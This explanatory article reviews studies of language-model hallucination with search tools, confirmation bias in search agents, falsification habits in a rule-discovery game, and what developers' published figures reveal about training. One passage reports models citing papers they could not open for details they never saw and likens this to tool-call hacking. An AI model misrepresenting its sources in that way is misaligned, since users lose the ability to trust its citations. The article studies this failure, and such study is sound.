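HalluHard has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. After the model answers, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time. Every question tells the model to cite sources for its factual claims.

A judge model then takes individual claims from the answers and searches for the cited sources, reading the full text where it can, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as described or doesn't support the claim. In one example, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper but claimed that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. For coding, the judge instead looks through the whole response for packages, imports or function calls that don't exist.

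"Hallucination" here therefore means an unsupported claim, not necessarily a false one. The table gives rates for the two models the team tested with search. The rates are percentages of claims in the first three rows and of whole responses for coding, so the average mixes two units.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
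| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5 and helped both models most on research papers and medical guidelines. The two increases, for Opus 4.5 on coding and GPT-5.2 on legal cases, are small enough to be due to chance. Both companies have since released newer models, so these rates don't describe their current products.

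The two checks lead to different conclusions about what search achieved. The next table covers the research questions. Its last column is the share of claims that passed both checks divided by the share with a valid reference, so it shows how often a real source supported the claim.

| Model | Failed reference check | Failed content check | Supported, if the source was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 26% |
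| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 51% |

With search, both models nearly always cited a real source, but the real sources GPT-5.2 cited failed to support its claims about half the time. Fan and colleagues say this is partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers and Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, so some of Claude's advantage may come from choosing sources it could read.

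A model that can't open a paper could look for another version, claim only what the abstract supports, or tell the user that it hasn't read the rest. Citing the paper for details it hasn't seen looks much like tool-call hacking. But HalluHard scores only the finished answer, so its results don't distinguish models that ignored a page from models that never read it.

The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims, it agreed with the consensus of two human annotators on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of content checks. The annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content checks. Errors of this size matter when the measured rate is about 30%, but they are unlikely to explain a fall of 54 points.

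### Repeated errors, reasoning and abstention

On the three subjects that required citations, hallucinations became more common as the conversation went on. Between 3% and 20% of the false references in a model's first answer reappeared in later ones. Fan and colleagues argue that the model builds on its earlier mistakes because its context includes everything it has already written. A false claim can then become apparent evidence for the next answer. In coding, the hallucination rate tended to fall, perhaps because the follow-up questions were narrower.

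More reasoning didn't reliably help either. On legal cases without search, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium effort and 25.7% with high effort. For Opus 4.5 it stayed at about 45% at every level, although the number of different sources cited rose from 734 at low effort to 1,073 at high effort, which gave users more references to check.

The team also asked 350 short questions to see when models abstain. Some were about artworks or papers that don't exist, and others used the same wording to ask about real but little-known ones. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and more likely to make up answers about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has usually learned a little about a real item, so a guess has some chance of being right. This fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that ordinary scoring encourages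 guessing, but the test didn't vary how any model was trained.

HalluHard's main score gives no credit for abstaining, since "I don't know" contains no factual claim to check. The score therefore can't show whether search also makes these models less likely to abstain, as it did for most models in the over-searching study.

### Searching after a wrong suggestion

A model may fail to find good evidence because it searches mainly for support for an answer it already has. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tests this with collections of 19 to 29 documents about fictional people and events, so a model can't recall the answers from training. The model has one tool that searches by keyword and returns up to three titles with short snippets, and another that opens a document in full.

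In one test, the model had to find out who wrote the "Tannerholt Meridian Tables". The correct answer is Dagny Vantiel, but some documents support Maren Corvane. The researchers asked the question once by itself and once with a note in which the user said they believed the answer was Maren Corvane but weren't sure, and asked the model to check. The model could make up to eight tool calls.

The table shows how much the wrong suggestion reduced three measures, in percentage points. "Found" means a document supporting the right answer appeared in the search results, and "opened" means the model opened at least one such document. Negative numbers are increases.

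| Model | Accuracy | Found | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |

The models went wrong at different points. The two GPT models often failed to find the opposing documents. When Sol opened one, it almost never gave the user's wrong answer. Qwen3-Next usually found the documents but opened them less often. MiniMax opened them in most trials but still gave the user's wrong answer in 45% of those trials. The three larger Claude models showed no detectable loss of accuracy.

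The search tool may explain part of the GPT result. Luna often put the suggested name in its queries, which is a natural way to check a suggestion. But a keyword search for "Maren Corvane" favours documents that contain that name, and these can easily fill all three results. A search engine that matches by meaning might have returned both candidates.

It is also unclear whether these errors are confirmation bias in the usual sense, because the models may have trusted the user or tried to agree with them. When each model instead had to state its own hypothesis before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

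### Telling the model to look for opposing evidence

Xiao and Yu then kept the wrong suggestion and added an instruction to "explicitly search for evidence against your current leading hypothesis". Qwen3-Next opened opposing documents 22.5 points more often, and its accuracy rose by 23.0 points. MiniMax opened them 7.0 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30.1 points, while the share of trials in which it opened opposing evidence changed by only 1.5 points. The wrong suggestion had lowered its accuracy by only 21.2 points, so the instruction must have done more than cancel that effect. It may have changed how the model weighed the documents it was already reading. Sonnet 4.6, which the suggestion hadn't misled, barely changed.

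A second instruction was to read at least one source for each candidate the models had seen. It hardly changed Qwen3-Next's accuracy, even though this model's main problem was not opening such sources. Xiao and Yu call both tests exploratory, and nobody has yet shown which instruction helps with which kind of failure.

A process reward for opening opposing documents would have scored MiniMax's behaviour as progress even as its answers got worse.

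### The first result and the dead end

The order of search results also affected the answers. In another test, the first page of results always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one irrelevant document. The researchers swapped the order of the right and wrong documents and allowed three tool calls. Putting the wrong document first made models more likely to give that document's answer, by between 7.6 points (GLM-5) and 66.0 points (MiniMax). When the prompt supplied all the relevant documents in full, order had a detectable effect only on Qwen3-Next.

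Having all the documents makes the question easier in other ways. In the paper's worked example, three documents support the right answer and two support the wrong one. A model that reads one of each has balanced evidence, so it can reasonably decline to choose. GLM-5 declined in 89% of trials and Opus 5 in only 3%. GLM-5's smaller order effect may come from its caution, since declining to choose can't count as a wrong choice.

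Opus 5 erred by leaving evidence unread. When the wrong document came first, it opened the document supporting the right answer in only 58 of 200 trials. It gave the wrong answer in none of those 58 trials and in 43% of the others, so reading one more page would probably have helped. MiniMax opened that document in 181 trials but still gave the wrong answer in 66% of them, so it needed to make better use of what it had read.

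The researchers also tested whether models abandon an unproductive line of search. They filled the context with ten earlier search steps that followed a false lead, and compared this with ten irrelevant steps of about the same length. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search in 23.5% of trials after the false lead and 87% after the irrelevant steps. Seven other models were 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points less likely to switch after the false lead. Describing the earlier work as the model's own rather than another assistant's made no detectable difference.

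So a longer history of searching does not always help. Agents trained to keep searching, like those in the verifiable-beliefs experiment, may also need practice at changing direction.

### Testing a guess by trying to refute it

Peter Wason's 1960 experiment on rule discovery measured more directly whether people try to refute their own guesses. He showed people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule behind them by proposing other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Suppose someone guesses "even numbers that rise by two" and tests 8, 10, 12. They get a yes, which is consistent with their guess. They could refute it by testing 1, 2, 3, which also gets a yes even though it doesn't fit the guess.

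Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted this game for language models in *Failing to Falsify*. In each of up to 45 rounds, the model states a guess, proposes a triple and learns whether the triple fits the hidden rule. They tested eight models over 80 games each. Three ran both with and without a thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it replies, so there were eleven set-ups.

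The measure of bias is the number of tests that contradict the model's current guess divided by the number that agree with it. A low ratio isn't always a fault, because a test that agrees with the guess can still refute it. If the guess is "increasing numbers" and the rule is "increasing even numbers", then 1, 2, 3 fits the guess but not the rule. The hidden rules in this study are generally broad, so contradictory tests are usually more informative.

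The researchers also tried two prompts based on methods that help people. In "Think in opposites", they told the model to choose a property of its last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. In "Dual goal", they told it to find two complementary rules, called DAX and MED, and labeled each triple DAX or MED instead of answering yes or no. A triple that would have received a "no" is then an example of MED, which the model also has to work out. The table gives averages calculated from the results for each model.

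| Prompt | Solved, thinking | Ratio, thinking | Solved, no thinking | Ratio, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42% | 0.30 | 19% | 0.44 |
| Think in opposites | 55% | 0.46 | 25% | 0.50 |
| Dual goal | 57% | 0.65 | 13% | 0.46 |

The paper's headline increase, from 42% to 56%, matches only the results for the six set-ups with thinking, averaged over the two prompts. Without thinking, one prompt helped slightly and the other seems to have hurt.

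Thinking helped models find the rule, but not because they tested their guesses more severely. With thinking switched on, Qwen3-32B solved 41% of games instead of 33%, while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. This agrees with the earlier finding that extended reasoning improves a model's conclusions more than its choice of evidence.

Set-ups with a higher ratio tended to have more solved games. It is unclear which caused which, because a model that is stuck may keep proposing triples that fit its guess, so failing could itself lower the ratio. Comparing prompts gives better evidence of cause, because the researchers controlled them. But the dual goal prompt raised the ratio much more than the thinking in opposites prompt did, and models solved only slightly more games with it.

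### Training the habit without a reward

Jhaveri and colleagues next tried to make the habit permanent. They collected 72,000 turns in which a model prompted to think in opposites proposed a triple, including turns from games it never solved. They then trained models to reproduce these turns without the special prompt. The training was pure imitation, with no reward for solving the game or choosing an informative test.

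A model trained on its own prompted turns did about as well without the prompt as it had with it. After the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained to imitate the prompted 32-billion-parameter model, its success rate almost tripled from 21%. That larger gain comes from both the habit of testing opposites and whatever else the smaller model learned from the stronger one.

The trained models also beat their untrained versions on a different puzzle, the Blicket test, where a model places objects on a machine to work out which ones switch it on. However, they did worse than models given the special prompt for that puzzle.

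On mathematics problems, the researchers told each model when its answer was wrong and gave it up to five more attempts. The trained 8-billion-parameter model eventually solved 60% of the AIME 2025 problems, compared with 33% for the untrained one, and 40% of a harder set, compared with 30%. The gains for the 32-billion-parameter model were smaller and not statistically significant.

These retries are easier than web research in one important way, because the model is told that its first answer was wrong, while a search agent usually has to discover its own errors. Jhaveri and colleagues didn't test their trained models on search, and Xiao and Yu's result for MiniMax suggests that looking for opposing evidence may not be enough in that setting.

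### What developers' figures can reveal about training

Readers need to separate three kinds of information to judge whether rewards explain how a released model uses evidence. A behaviour guideline, such as one that the model should admit uncertainty, describes what the developer wants. A description of how the developer scored the model during training shows what was rewarded. A test of the finished model measures its behaviour, which may match the guideline without showing how the developer achieved it.

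Nakano and colleagues disclosed the reward behind WebGPT, so readers could see why it might favour convincing references over representative ones.

A hallucination rate published at a model's launch is much less informative. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% about three hours later. The rate for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol also changed, from 12.2% to 9.4%. Together, the changes lowered Astra's rate from about a third of Sol's to about a fifth. OpenAI told Fortune that it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the available model's performance.

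Readers can't tell from either version of the figure which reward was used in training. They also can't compare the figure directly with HalluHard's rates, because a hallucination rate depends on the questions, the tools and the definition of a hallucination. In HalluHard alone, the rate for Opus 4.5 without search ranged from 25.7% on coding to 85.6% on medical guidelines.

The experiments with known rewards show why it is hard to infer a model's training from its behaviour. The trained agents in SeekBench answered less often without good evidence, although this was not part of their reward, and a better search engine improved Search-R1's calibration more than a calibration reward did. A low hallucination rate in a released model could come from a reward for truthfulness, a reward for correct answers, better search, or imitation of careful examples.

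The same problem affects comparisons between developers. Wrong suggestions misled the GPT-5.6 models but not the larger Claude models. This does not establish that Anthropic rewards truthfulness more strongly, because the models differ in much more than their rewards, the keyword search may have penalised one style of query, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was misled too. HalluHard's comparison of the same model with and without search is more informative, but it shows the effect of the tool, not of the training.

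Tests like these can't show how the reward affected a model's search for evidence if the developer hasn't disclosed that reward. A developer could measure the effect by training two copies of a model with different rewards and giving both the same search tool. Publishing both models' searches, abstentions and accuracy would show whether the reward changed how they looked for evidence or only how they reported it.
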